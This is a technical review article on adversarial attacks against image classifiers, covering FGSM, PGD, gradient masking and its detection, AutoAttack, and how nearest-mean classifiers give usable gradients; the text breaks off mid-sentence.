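# Nearest-mean classifiers, usable gradients and why gradient-masking defences fail

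## Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person may not notice, and the network mislabels a picture it had labelled correctly before. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They credit the discovery of the effect to Szegedy and colleagues, whose earlier work also found that the same altered picture often fools networks with different designs and training data.

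Researchers have proposed many defences, meaning changes to a model or its training that should make it resist adversarial examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence. A recurring cause of failure is gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not help to find the adversarial examples that exist. One suggested way round it is the nearest-mean classifier, which gives an input the label of the class whose average feature vector is closest to the input's own. To judge that suggestion, one needs to know how attackers use gradients.

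### The threat model

Whether an altered picture counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which is fixed beforehand. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

The usual restriction on capability is a limit, written ε (epsilon), on the size of the perturbation. The commonest measure of size is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software normally rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range, and to do so for every value in the picture at once. If t is the true label of the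 input x, then a valid image x′ is an adversarial example when

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and the classifier's label for x′ is not t.

The limit has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) mention an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, although any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture a uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect a norm-based limit. They defend using one because it makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

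A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and every detail of the defence. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs for the inputs they send. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complain that authors use these terms for different assumptions. In their view, a convincing threat model lets the attacker know at least the architecture and training algorithm, and query the model. This view reflects Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure when its workings are public. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.

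### From pixels to a label

A classifier works in stages. Most of the network is a feature extractor, which turns the input x into a list of numbers z, the features. A final layer turns the features into one score for each class; these scores are the logits, here written sⱼ for class j, and the label is the class with the highest one. (A nearest-mean classifier keeps the feature extractor and replaces the final layer.) The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

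pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Since a higher logit always gives a higher probability, the softmax never changes the label. It matters because the usual loss, the number that training pushes down, depends on it. That loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class t:

CE = −log pₜ = −sₜ + log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The margin is simpler. It is the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class:

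m = sₜ − max sⱼ, over all j ≠ t

A negative margin means the classifier has chosen the wrong label. Suppose three classes have logits 5, 3 and 0, and the first is the true class. The margin is 2, the softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.88, and the cross-entropy is 0.13. If an attacker shifts the logits to 3.5, 4 and 0, the margin falls to −0.5, the true class's probability falls to 0.37, and the cross-entropy rises to about 0.99.

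Cross-entropy and the margin usually move together, but only the margin has a fixed value at which the label flips. With ten classes, a true-class probability of 0.19 gives a correct label if the other nine classes have 0.09 each, and the cross-entropy is 1.66. A true-class probability of 0.45 gives a wrong label if a single rival has 0.55, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy is therefore maximising a proxy for misclassification. The attacker can instead maximise the negative of the margin, which is called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner.

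### Following the gradient

An attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, keeping fixed the weights that training adjusts to lower it. The rates of change for all the pixel values form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the gradient has 3,072 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in a single backward pass.

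The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses this gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. At ε = 8/255, a colour value of 120 with a derivative of −0.0003 drops to 112, and a value of 200 with a derivative of 0.9 rises to 208. Any non-zero derivative, however small, moves its colour value by the full allowance.

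The formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. A perturbation η then changes the loss by the sum, over all pixel values, of each change times its derivative. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, this sum is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. This also explains how invisible changes can do so much damage. If all 3,072 derivatives have size 0.02, each value contributes only about 0.0006 to the loss, but the contributions all have the same sign and add up to 1.9. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the loss by about 0.03, because most of its contributions cancel.

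The calculation is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s; its error rate was 1.6% on the ordinary images and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the linear approximation is accurate only close to x. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) illustrates this with a small network whose loss surface curves so sharply around the input that the single step misses most of the achievable increase in loss.

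Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry and colleagues made standard, copes better with curvature because it takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, t)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Despite the "descent" in the method's name, the attacker tries to increase the loss. The search usually starts at a random point within the limit, and the attacker can repeat it from other random points and keep the best result. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with seven steps of two levels each and a limit of eight levels, so a pixel value could move far enough to reach the edge of the allowed range and turn back.

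They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points with very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was too optimistic in general. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

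Neither FGSM nor PGD, in the form above, uses the length of the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker keeps only the signs. Under an ℓ₂ limit, which caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, the attacker rescales the gradient to length one and keeps only its direction, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out. So a gradient can be tiny and still do its work. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient, which Croce and Hein write out, makes this concrete:

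∇ₓCE = −(1 − pₜ) ∇ₓsₜ + Σ pⱼ ∇ₓsⱼ, with the sum over all j ≠ t

With only two classes, the loss gradient reduces to −(1 − pₜ) ∇ₓm, the downhill direction of the margin multiplied by a positive number. When the margin is 10, that number is about 1/22,000. Multiplying by it shortens the gradient but doesn't change the sign of any component, so FGSM produces exactly the same image from the loss gradient as from −∇ₓm.

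The argument holds only if the computed gradient is nonzero. If pₜ is so close to 1 that finite-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't change. The argument also doesn't establish that the direction is a good one. On a jagged loss surface, following the gradient may not help the attack even when the gradient isn't small.

### Attacks without gradients

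An attacker who has no gradient, or does not trust the one available, can use other information. If the model returns its scores, the attacker can change the input slightly and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can use the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, takes small random steps towards the original picture, and keeps only those after which the label is still wrong. This takes far more queries than a gradient attack, but on Brendel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network the median perturbation was slightly smaller than with the gradient-based attack of Carlini and Wagner. An attacker who cannot query the model can train a surrogate, a similar model with accessible gradients, and attack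 that in the hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. How well this works depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 50.0% under seven-step PGD on its own gradients, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training, barely below the 87.3% it scored on unaltered images.

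### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Such percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation limit. They can overestimate but never underestimate the true figure, which is the share of test inputs for which no adversarial example exists within that limit. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, since anyone can run the model on the altered picture, but a failed attack shows only that one search, from certain starting points and with a certain number of steps, found nothing. An adversarial example may still exist elsewhere within the limit.

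Nobody can close the gap by checking every possibility. Even if the attacker can use only whole levels, a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, which a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing.

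In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, improving the search lowered the bound for the same network from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Croce and Hein later ran four different attacks on a version of this network with a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Counting an input as lost if any attack succeeded, they got 44.04%. That correction was modest, but across the 49 non-randomised models in their comparison, the result was below the published figure for all but one, and more than ten percentage points below it for 13. Adversarially trained networks can also show large gaps. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a difference of over 22 points between the bound from PGD and the bound from its own attack on one such model for MNIST, a collection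 of handwritten digits.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small MNIST network together with a certificate that no attack with ε = 0.1 can push its test error above 35%, so its robust accuracy is at least 65%. Such a proof covers only the inputs it was computed for, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that most available techniques needed a network designed with the proof in mind. When a model has both lower and upper bounds, they can confine its robust accuracy to a narrow range. The most resistant MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison, at ε = 0.3, had a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and their four attacks together gave an upper bound of 93.96%.

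## Gradient masking: what it is and how it shows

Gradient masking is the condition in which a model's gradient is a poor guide to the adversarial examples that exist. An upper bound on robust accuracy is most misleading under this condition. The term comes from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who used it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave the attacker without a gradient to follow. They pointed out that a model defended this way is often still vulnerable to adversarial examples for a smooth version of the same model, so an attacker can build examples on a substitute. A model they had hardened against perturbations of ε = 0.15 mislabelled up to 71.25% of the examples built this way. The attack stopped working when they hardened the model against ε = 0.3, and they concluded that robustness to very small perturbations alone is a form of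 masking. In a survey later that year, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and co-authors expected a substitute to get round any defence that masks its gradients.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines gradient masking as the local gradient not usefully aligning with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. By this definition, a gradient can be masked even if it is large, smooth and correctly computed. How useful the gradient is also depends on the loss, which the attacker chooses.

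### Obfuscated gradients

In some models, masking arises because training produces weights whose gradients point the wrong way. In others, the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for these cases in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and distinguished three kinds.

Gradients are **shattered** when they are missing or incorrect, either because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative or because its arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000, so the derivative of the code at 0.68 is zero. Yet an attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8/255 can raise 0.68 to 0.711, which changes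 the seventh digit of the network's input to one. Rounding also removes useful gradients in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness at test time. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons in every layer each time the network runs. Backpropagation gives the gradient for that one selection, and the next run uses another. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients of k runs with different random draws r:

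∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] = E[∇ₓL(x, r)] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ)

Against activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues found ten runs per step enough.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise in very deep computations, typically when a defence feeds the output of one step into the next many times. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace the picture with a more probable one nearby before classifying it, and differentiating through that procedure multiplies a long chain of derivatives. If 200 factors each equal 0.5, their product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This rounding stops a sign-based attack, which could still use a very small gradient because it needs only the sign. If each factor equals 2, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

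### Robust models, masked models and models that fail to train

If PGD fails against a model, the model may be robust or it may be masked, and the accuracy under PGD can be the same in either case. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, uses a definition of robustness in which gradients play no part:

robustness = E[ ‖δ(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂ ]

Here δ(x) is the smallest perturbation that changes the label of x, and E is the average over the data. A defence that makes a model truly more robust moves the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, further from the data, which raises this number. Masking turns the gradient away from the boundary without moving it.

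Gomes plotted the loss of several CIFAR-10 networks along the direction of the initial gradient. In an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. In a defended network without masking, it rose much less. In the masked networks, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so an attacker who took one full step in that direction ended up where the loss was low. A model can have some robustness and some masking, so Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree.

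Gradient masking differs from the vanishing gradients that hamper training. In training, the derivative is taken with respect to the weights, and when it vanishes, the early layers get almost no signal and stop improving. Masking affects the derivative with respect to the input, which an attacker uses while the weights stay fixed. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, thermometer encoding comes before the first layer of weights, so backpropagation reaches every weight without passing through it, and the network trains normally even though its pixel gradients are zero. Masking is also harder to notice, because failed training produces poor accuracy while masking produces a good robustness score, which the model's owner has little reason to question.

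Masking can appear without anyone intending a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for paper ballots that, once trained, often output exactly [1, 0] or [0, 1]. In two of the architectures, the limits of floating-point arithmetic then gave the attacker zero gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2021) looks for masking in networks whose training protects the privacy of the people in the data.

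### Masking by label smoothing

Numerical instability still fits the 2018 classification as a cause of shattering, but *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports a case involving label smoothing that does not. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the true class towards 1. Label smoothing lowers that target to 1 − δ and divides the remaining δ equally among the other classes. With ten classes and δ = 0.75, the target is 0.25 for the true class and about 0.083 for each of the others, which a network can meet with a logit gap of only 1.1.

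To isolate the effect, Naseer and colleagues devised a training method called Mask-AT. It adds strong random noise to each training image, takes one FGSM step, clips the result to within ε = 8/255 of the original, and trains on the clipped image with smoothed labels. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with twenty steps of PGD. At one noise setting, changing only the label smoothing, from none to δ = 0.75, raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 75%. The masking became much weaker when they generated the training examples with ten attack steps instead of one.

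They then built an attack that also uses a surrogate model. It still differentiates through the defended model, but its loss includes the surrogate's logits and favours perturbations that make the two models' outputs similar. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, for larger networks that all used label smoothing. Feature scattering and adversarial mixup are published training methods, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training that lets the user adjust the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

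| Training method | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | PGD, CW loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 60.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 59.1% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| Feature scattering | 74.7% | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial mixup | 74.5% | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Mask-AT | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |

Smoothing alone cannot be the cause, since PGD-based adversarial training and TRADES also used it here and their accuracy barely changed. On CIFAR-10, feature scattering's accuracy was 68.6% under PGD and 40.9% under the guided attack, so that network seems to have had some robustness in addition to the masking.

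The theory behind the result is weaker than the experiment. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing always makes this difference smaller, so that training learns a smooth loss surface near the data. For the true class, this claim fails whenever the predicted probability is above 1 − δ/2. The attacker also does not use smoothed labels. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.25, the factor (1 − pₜ) in the attacker's cross-entropy gradient is 0.75, which is far from saturation. These objections do not rule out their suggestion that the surface is smooth close to the training data and that the local slope does not reveal the adversarial regions further out.

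### The usual symptoms

Evaluators usually infer masking from attacks that perform in the wrong order. Athalye and colleagues listed five such symptoms.

When gradients are masked, a one-step attack may beat an iterated one. PGD could take the FGSM step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum. Gomes is also suspicious when PGD does much better than FGSM, because this means that the gradient at the starting point was misleading. One of his networks, trained on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255, classified 71% of unaltered images correctly and 88.5% of images that FGSM had altered within the same limit. Under PGD its accuracy was zero, a weakness that testing with FGSM alone would have missed.

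Under gradient masking, a black-box attack may beat a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more about the model. If an attack that ignores the model's gradient works better, the gradient was not useful to the white-box attack.

Gradient masking can show when an attack with no limit on the perturbation falls short of 100% success. The attack could turn every picture grey, so any remaining accuracy means the search failed. In Gomes's comparison, unlimited PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0%, except for one trained with adversarial interpolation, which kept 4%.

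An attack's success may also grow little or unevenly as the perturbation limit ε rises, even though every perturbation allowed at a smaller limit is also allowed at a larger one. When Gomes doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell only from 73.5% to 70% for adversarial interpolation and from 67.5% to 61.5% for feature scattering. The other nine published defences he tested each lost at least 26 points. For one of the ballot classifiers, the attack's strength went up and down as ε grew.

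The remaining symptom is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points inside the limit finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Random changes mostly cancel out, as the earlier calculation for 3,072 pixel values showed, so a working gradient attack should have found them first.

These tests have no set thresholds. Naseer and colleagues write that feature scattering and adversarial mixup generally pass them. Gomes's figures for feature scattering partly support this: unlimited PGD succeeds completely, PGD beats FGSM, and the black-box attack and PGD are half a point apart. But accuracy falls only six points when the limit doubles, which looks like a warning sign. Whether the network passes depends on how large an increase in attack success the evaluator expects.

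### AutoAttack and its components

AutoAttack is the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, the Square attack, uses no gradient.

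If s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎ and s₍₃₎ are the three highest logits in descending order, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(sₜ − max sⱼ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎), with the maximum over all j ≠ t

The numerator contains the margin, and the denominator removes the scale of the logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 0 with the first class true, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. If a defence multiplies all logits by 100, the softmax gives the true class a probability that a computer rounds to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears. The DLR loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels do not change. The formula needs a third class, so it does not apply to two-class problems without modification. *Busting the Paper Ballot* uses a modified DLR loss to overcome the zero gradients of its classifiers.

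The Square attack is a random search. At each step it changes the colours in a randomly placed square patch, gets the model's scores, and keeps the change if the loss has risen. It works equally well whether the model's gradients are useful, misleading or absent, so the evaluator can compare its result with those of gradient attacks.

AutoAttack's final figure counts only the images that survive all four of its attacks, so the comparison has to use each attack's separate result. Naseer and colleagues give these results for feature scattering. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 44.8% under APGD with cross-entropy, 24.7% under Square, 8.3% under FAB and 3.0% under APGD with the DLR loss. Square, a blind search with 5,000 queries, lowered accuracy 20 points further than the cross-entropy attack did, which is a clear symptom of masking. The DLR result shows that the model's gradients were quite usable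 once the attacker changed the loss. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Square was by far the weakest of the four attacks, leaving accuracy at 65.7%, so the same comparison showed no sign of masking. Adding guidance from the surrogate nevertheless lowered accuracy under FAB from 15.8% to 7.9%.

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) proposed a defence and applied this kind of check to two rivals that modify an already trained network. CAAA shifts each input image in the direction that strengthens the network's current prediction. SODEF inserts a block, meant to damp the effect of perturbations, between the feature extractor and the final layer. They added each defence to the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255.

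| Attack | Network alone | With CAAA | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 52.50% | 75.51% | 64.11% |
| AutoAttack with more steps and restarts | 52.45% | 74.61% | 55.09% |
| Square | 59.23% | 78.51% | 59.54% |
| RayS | 59.94% | 60.14% | 82.06% |
| AutoAttack examples made on the network alone | 52.50% | 52.51% | 61.38% |
| Best of nine attacks for each image | 52.45% | 52.45% | 52.95% |

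RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, does 15 points better against CAAA than AutoAttack does. This gap reveals the gradient masking. The Square attack does not reveal it, perhaps because CAAA changes the scores that Square relies on but seldom changes the label, so RayS is in effect attacking the original network. An attacker does even better by ignoring the defence and reusing adversarial examples made for the original network.

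Against SODEF the roles are reversed, with Square beating AutoAttack and RayS doing badly. (Kulkarni and Weng's text pairs the attacks with the wrong defences; the pairing here follows their figures.) This result is harder to interpret than they suggest, because AutoAttack includes Square and should do at least as well as Square alone. They do not explain the discrepancy. The longer AutoAttack run is firmer evidence, since it lowers SODEF's accuracy by nine more points and the original network's by almost none. Under the best of nine attacks, CAAA's gain of 23 points disappears and SODEF's gain of nearly 12 shrinks to half a point.

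### A defence that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five symptoms might not cover every case of gradient masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) set out to refute this with a single counterexample.

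They chose Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), whose own authors had reported that it showed none of the symptoms. PNI adds random noise to the weights or the intermediate values of a network each time it runs:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢ · η, where η is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here σ is the spread of the values v within the layer, and training adjusts the coefficient αᵢ together with the weights. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using adversarial training with and without PNI. They attacked each network with ten-step PGD and five restarts, first with ordinary gradients and then with EOT over 25 noise samples.

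At ε = 4/255, the network defended only by adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 50.94%. Adding noise to the weights, with one coefficient per layer, appeared to raise it to 60.60%. With EOT, the noisy network's accuracy was 44.50%, more than six points below the network without noise. The experiment covered 16 combinations of noise type, ε and architecture, including a transformer tested on all 1,000 classes with five noise samples. In all 16, PNI raised accuracy under ordinary PGD but lowered it under PGD with EOT. Under FGSM with EOT, however, seven of the noisy networks stayed above their baselines.

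Popovic and colleagues relied on the original PNI paper's report that PNI passed the five tests, and did not repeat them on their own networks. PGD beats FGSM throughout their results, so that symptom of masking is absent. The checklist probably misses PNI because the noise degrades the gradient without destroying it. More steps and larger limits still help the attacker, and a white-box attack can still beat a black-box one. The tests detect gradients that are nearly useless, but PNI's gradients were good enough to produce the expected order of attack strength, though too noisy to show how weak the network was. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the tests, but caution that some cases may still go undetected.

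### What evaluators do and recommend now

Some recent papers still rely on the checklist. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not obfuscate gradients because attacks improve with more iterations and larger perturbations, and because Square is the weakest attack in AutoAttack. PNI's record and the SVHN result above show how little such evidence can rule out. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against masking on the grounds that white-box attacks had a strong effect while examples transferred from other models had almost none. Poor transfer may just mean that the surrogate was a bad match. The study leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

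Other checks examine the gradient itself. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed slope of the loss in a random direction v with the slope that results from moving the input a small distance h each way:

v · ∇ₓL ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h

For the defence in that paper, the two nearly agreed, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, with a median length of 1.67. This rules out a missing or wrongly computed derivative. It does not show that the gradient leads to an adversarial example, and a masked model with a smooth surface, such as one trained by Mask-AT, would presumably pass the same check. *Keep It Real* (2025), which attacks defences that clean images by compressing them, tests more directly whether the gradient carries information by replacing one compression model's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which suggests that the original gradient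 gave the attacker almost no useful information.

Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. For the defence they examined, which averages many noisy versions of an image at different resolutions, the plot was full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made it much smoother, so randomness was the main cause of the spikes.

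They also ran a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that checks the attack rather than the defence. The evaluator retrains the model's last layer so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. If the attack fails to find one, it is too weak. The original attack succeeded in only 60% of cases, which was enough reason to distrust its results.

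AutoAttack, a standard tool, left this defence with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but attacks that Zhang and colleagues and a second team adapted to the defence left it with 10.9%. They conclude that authors should try every attack strategy they can think of before claiming robustness. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, no single testing procedure yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems.

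Attacks also need checking. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation contained a bug that let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. They now save the adversarial images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original defence.

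## How a nearest-mean classifier assigns labels, and what gradient it gives

Feature scattering lost nearly all its apparent robustness on CIFAR-100 when the attacker used the gradient of differences between logits instead of the gradient of the cross-entropy. The argument for nearest-mean classifiers is also based on logit differences. In these classifiers, the differences are linear in the features, so their gradient with respect to the features is constant and does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident.

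### The rule

To build the classifier, one runs the feature extractor over the training data and averages the feature vectors of each class. If class j has Nⱼ training images, its mean is

μⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σ zᵢ, with the sum over the training images of class j

The classifier gives an input with features z the label j of the nearest class mean μⱼ, which is also the one with the smallest squared distance ‖z − μⱼ‖². The final step has no weights to train, and adding a class only requires computing its mean. *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to the beginnings of artificial intelligence and calls it arguably the simplest classifier.

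A nearest-mean classifier can fail when a class does not gather around its centre. If a class forms two separate clumps, for example, its mean falls in the gap between them, where the class may have no members. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) illustrates the weakness with two classes whose means lie close together, both among the points of the first class. Its remedy is to split each class into groups, store a mean for each group, and give a new input the class of the nearest mean. This requires choosing the number of groups beforehand.

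### Class means in deep networks

In a deep network the assumption is easier to meet, because training can shape the features. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) uses class means to let a network learn new classes over time without keeping all the old data. An ordinary final layer stores a weight vector for each class. When later training changes the feature extractor, the weights for old classes no longer match the features, and accuracy on those classes collapses. iCaRL avoids this problem by recomputing the class means with the new extractor from a few stored images per class. It picks these images one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the average of the stored features closest to the mean of the whole class. The network still has a conventional output layer, but iCaRL uses it only in training and assigns labels using the class means.

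DeepNCM, by Guerriero and colleagues, also uses one mean per class. Wang and colleagues object that a single mean cannot capture the variety within a class, and they consider DeepNCM's results weak even on small datasets. Their method, Deep Nearest Centroids, clusters the training features of each class and stores several sub-centroids per class. They train the feature extractor with cross-entropy, using the negative distance to a class's nearest sub-centroid as its logit. Recomputing the sub-centroids after every update would take a pass over the whole training set, so they keep running estimates, which slows training on ImageNet by about 5%. Accuracy was 0.23 to 0.24 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 to 0.32 points higher on ImageNet than for the same networks with an ordinary final layer. Nearest-mean classification therefore need not reduce ordinary accuracy. These methods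 were not designed as defences. Rebuffi and colleagues wanted to add classes, and Wang and colleagues wanted decisions that people can inspect.

As the features change, a nearest-mean classifier's label stays the same until it suddenly switches, so its derivative is zero or undefined, as it is for every classifier. The squared distances used to choose the label change smoothly with the features, so both a training procedure and an attacker with access to the model can differentiate them. Deep Nearest Centroids trains its feature extractor through these distances. Lesort, George and Rish (2022), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write that classifiers of this kind are not differentiable and so cannot train the feature extractor directly. That claim is too strong, because it is true of the label but not of the distances.

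### Why the score differences are linear

To get scores where higher is better, take the negative squared distance, sⱼ = −‖z − μⱼ‖², and expand it:

sⱼ = −‖z‖² + 2μⱼ·z − ‖μⱼ‖²

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The first term, −‖z‖², is the same for every class. It cancels when one subtracts the score of a rival class j from the score of the true class t:

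sₜ − sⱼ = 2(μₜ − μⱼ)·z + ‖μⱼ‖² − ‖μₜ‖²

What remains is linear in z, and its gradient with respect to the features is

∇_z(sₜ − sⱼ) = 2(μₜ − μⱼ)

This vector is the same for every input, however confident the classifier is, and it is zero only if the two classes have the same mean. The two scores are equal on a flat surface that bisects the line between the means at right angles. Dividing the score difference by the length of its gradient, 2‖μₜ − μⱼ‖, gives the exact distance from z to that surface.

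With more than two classes, the margin compares the true class with the highest-scoring rival. Its gradient is constant while the same rival scores highest and jumps when a different one does. Sub-centroids divide the feature space into smaller pieces. With squared Euclidean distances, the gradient within each piece is twice the difference between the nearest sub-centroid of the true class and the nearest one of the rival.

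The result depends on taking the difference between squared distances. The squared distance to the true mean alone has the gradient 2(z − μₜ), which is zero when the features z lie exactly on the mean. At that point, the gradient gives no direction to an attacker who only tries to push an input away from its own class.

The gradient also depends on whether the distances are squared. Suppose two classes have means (6, 0) and (−6, 0). Features at (7, 0) are 1 away from the first mean and 13 from the second, and features at (8, 0) are 2 and 14 away. The difference between the plain distances is 12 in both cases, and its gradient is zero along this stretch of the axis. The difference between the squared distances rises from 168 to 192. Both versions always give the same label, so a nearest-mean classifier can supply a useful gradient or none depending on which version it uses for its scores.

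### An ordinary final layer does the same

The final layer of a standard network multiplies the features by a weight vector Wⱼ for each class and adds a number bⱼ, called the bias. Its logits are Wⱼ·z + bⱼ, so the difference between two of them is linear in z as well, with the constant gradient Wₜ − Wⱼ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, make the connection exact by rewriting the softmax of such a layer in terms of distances:

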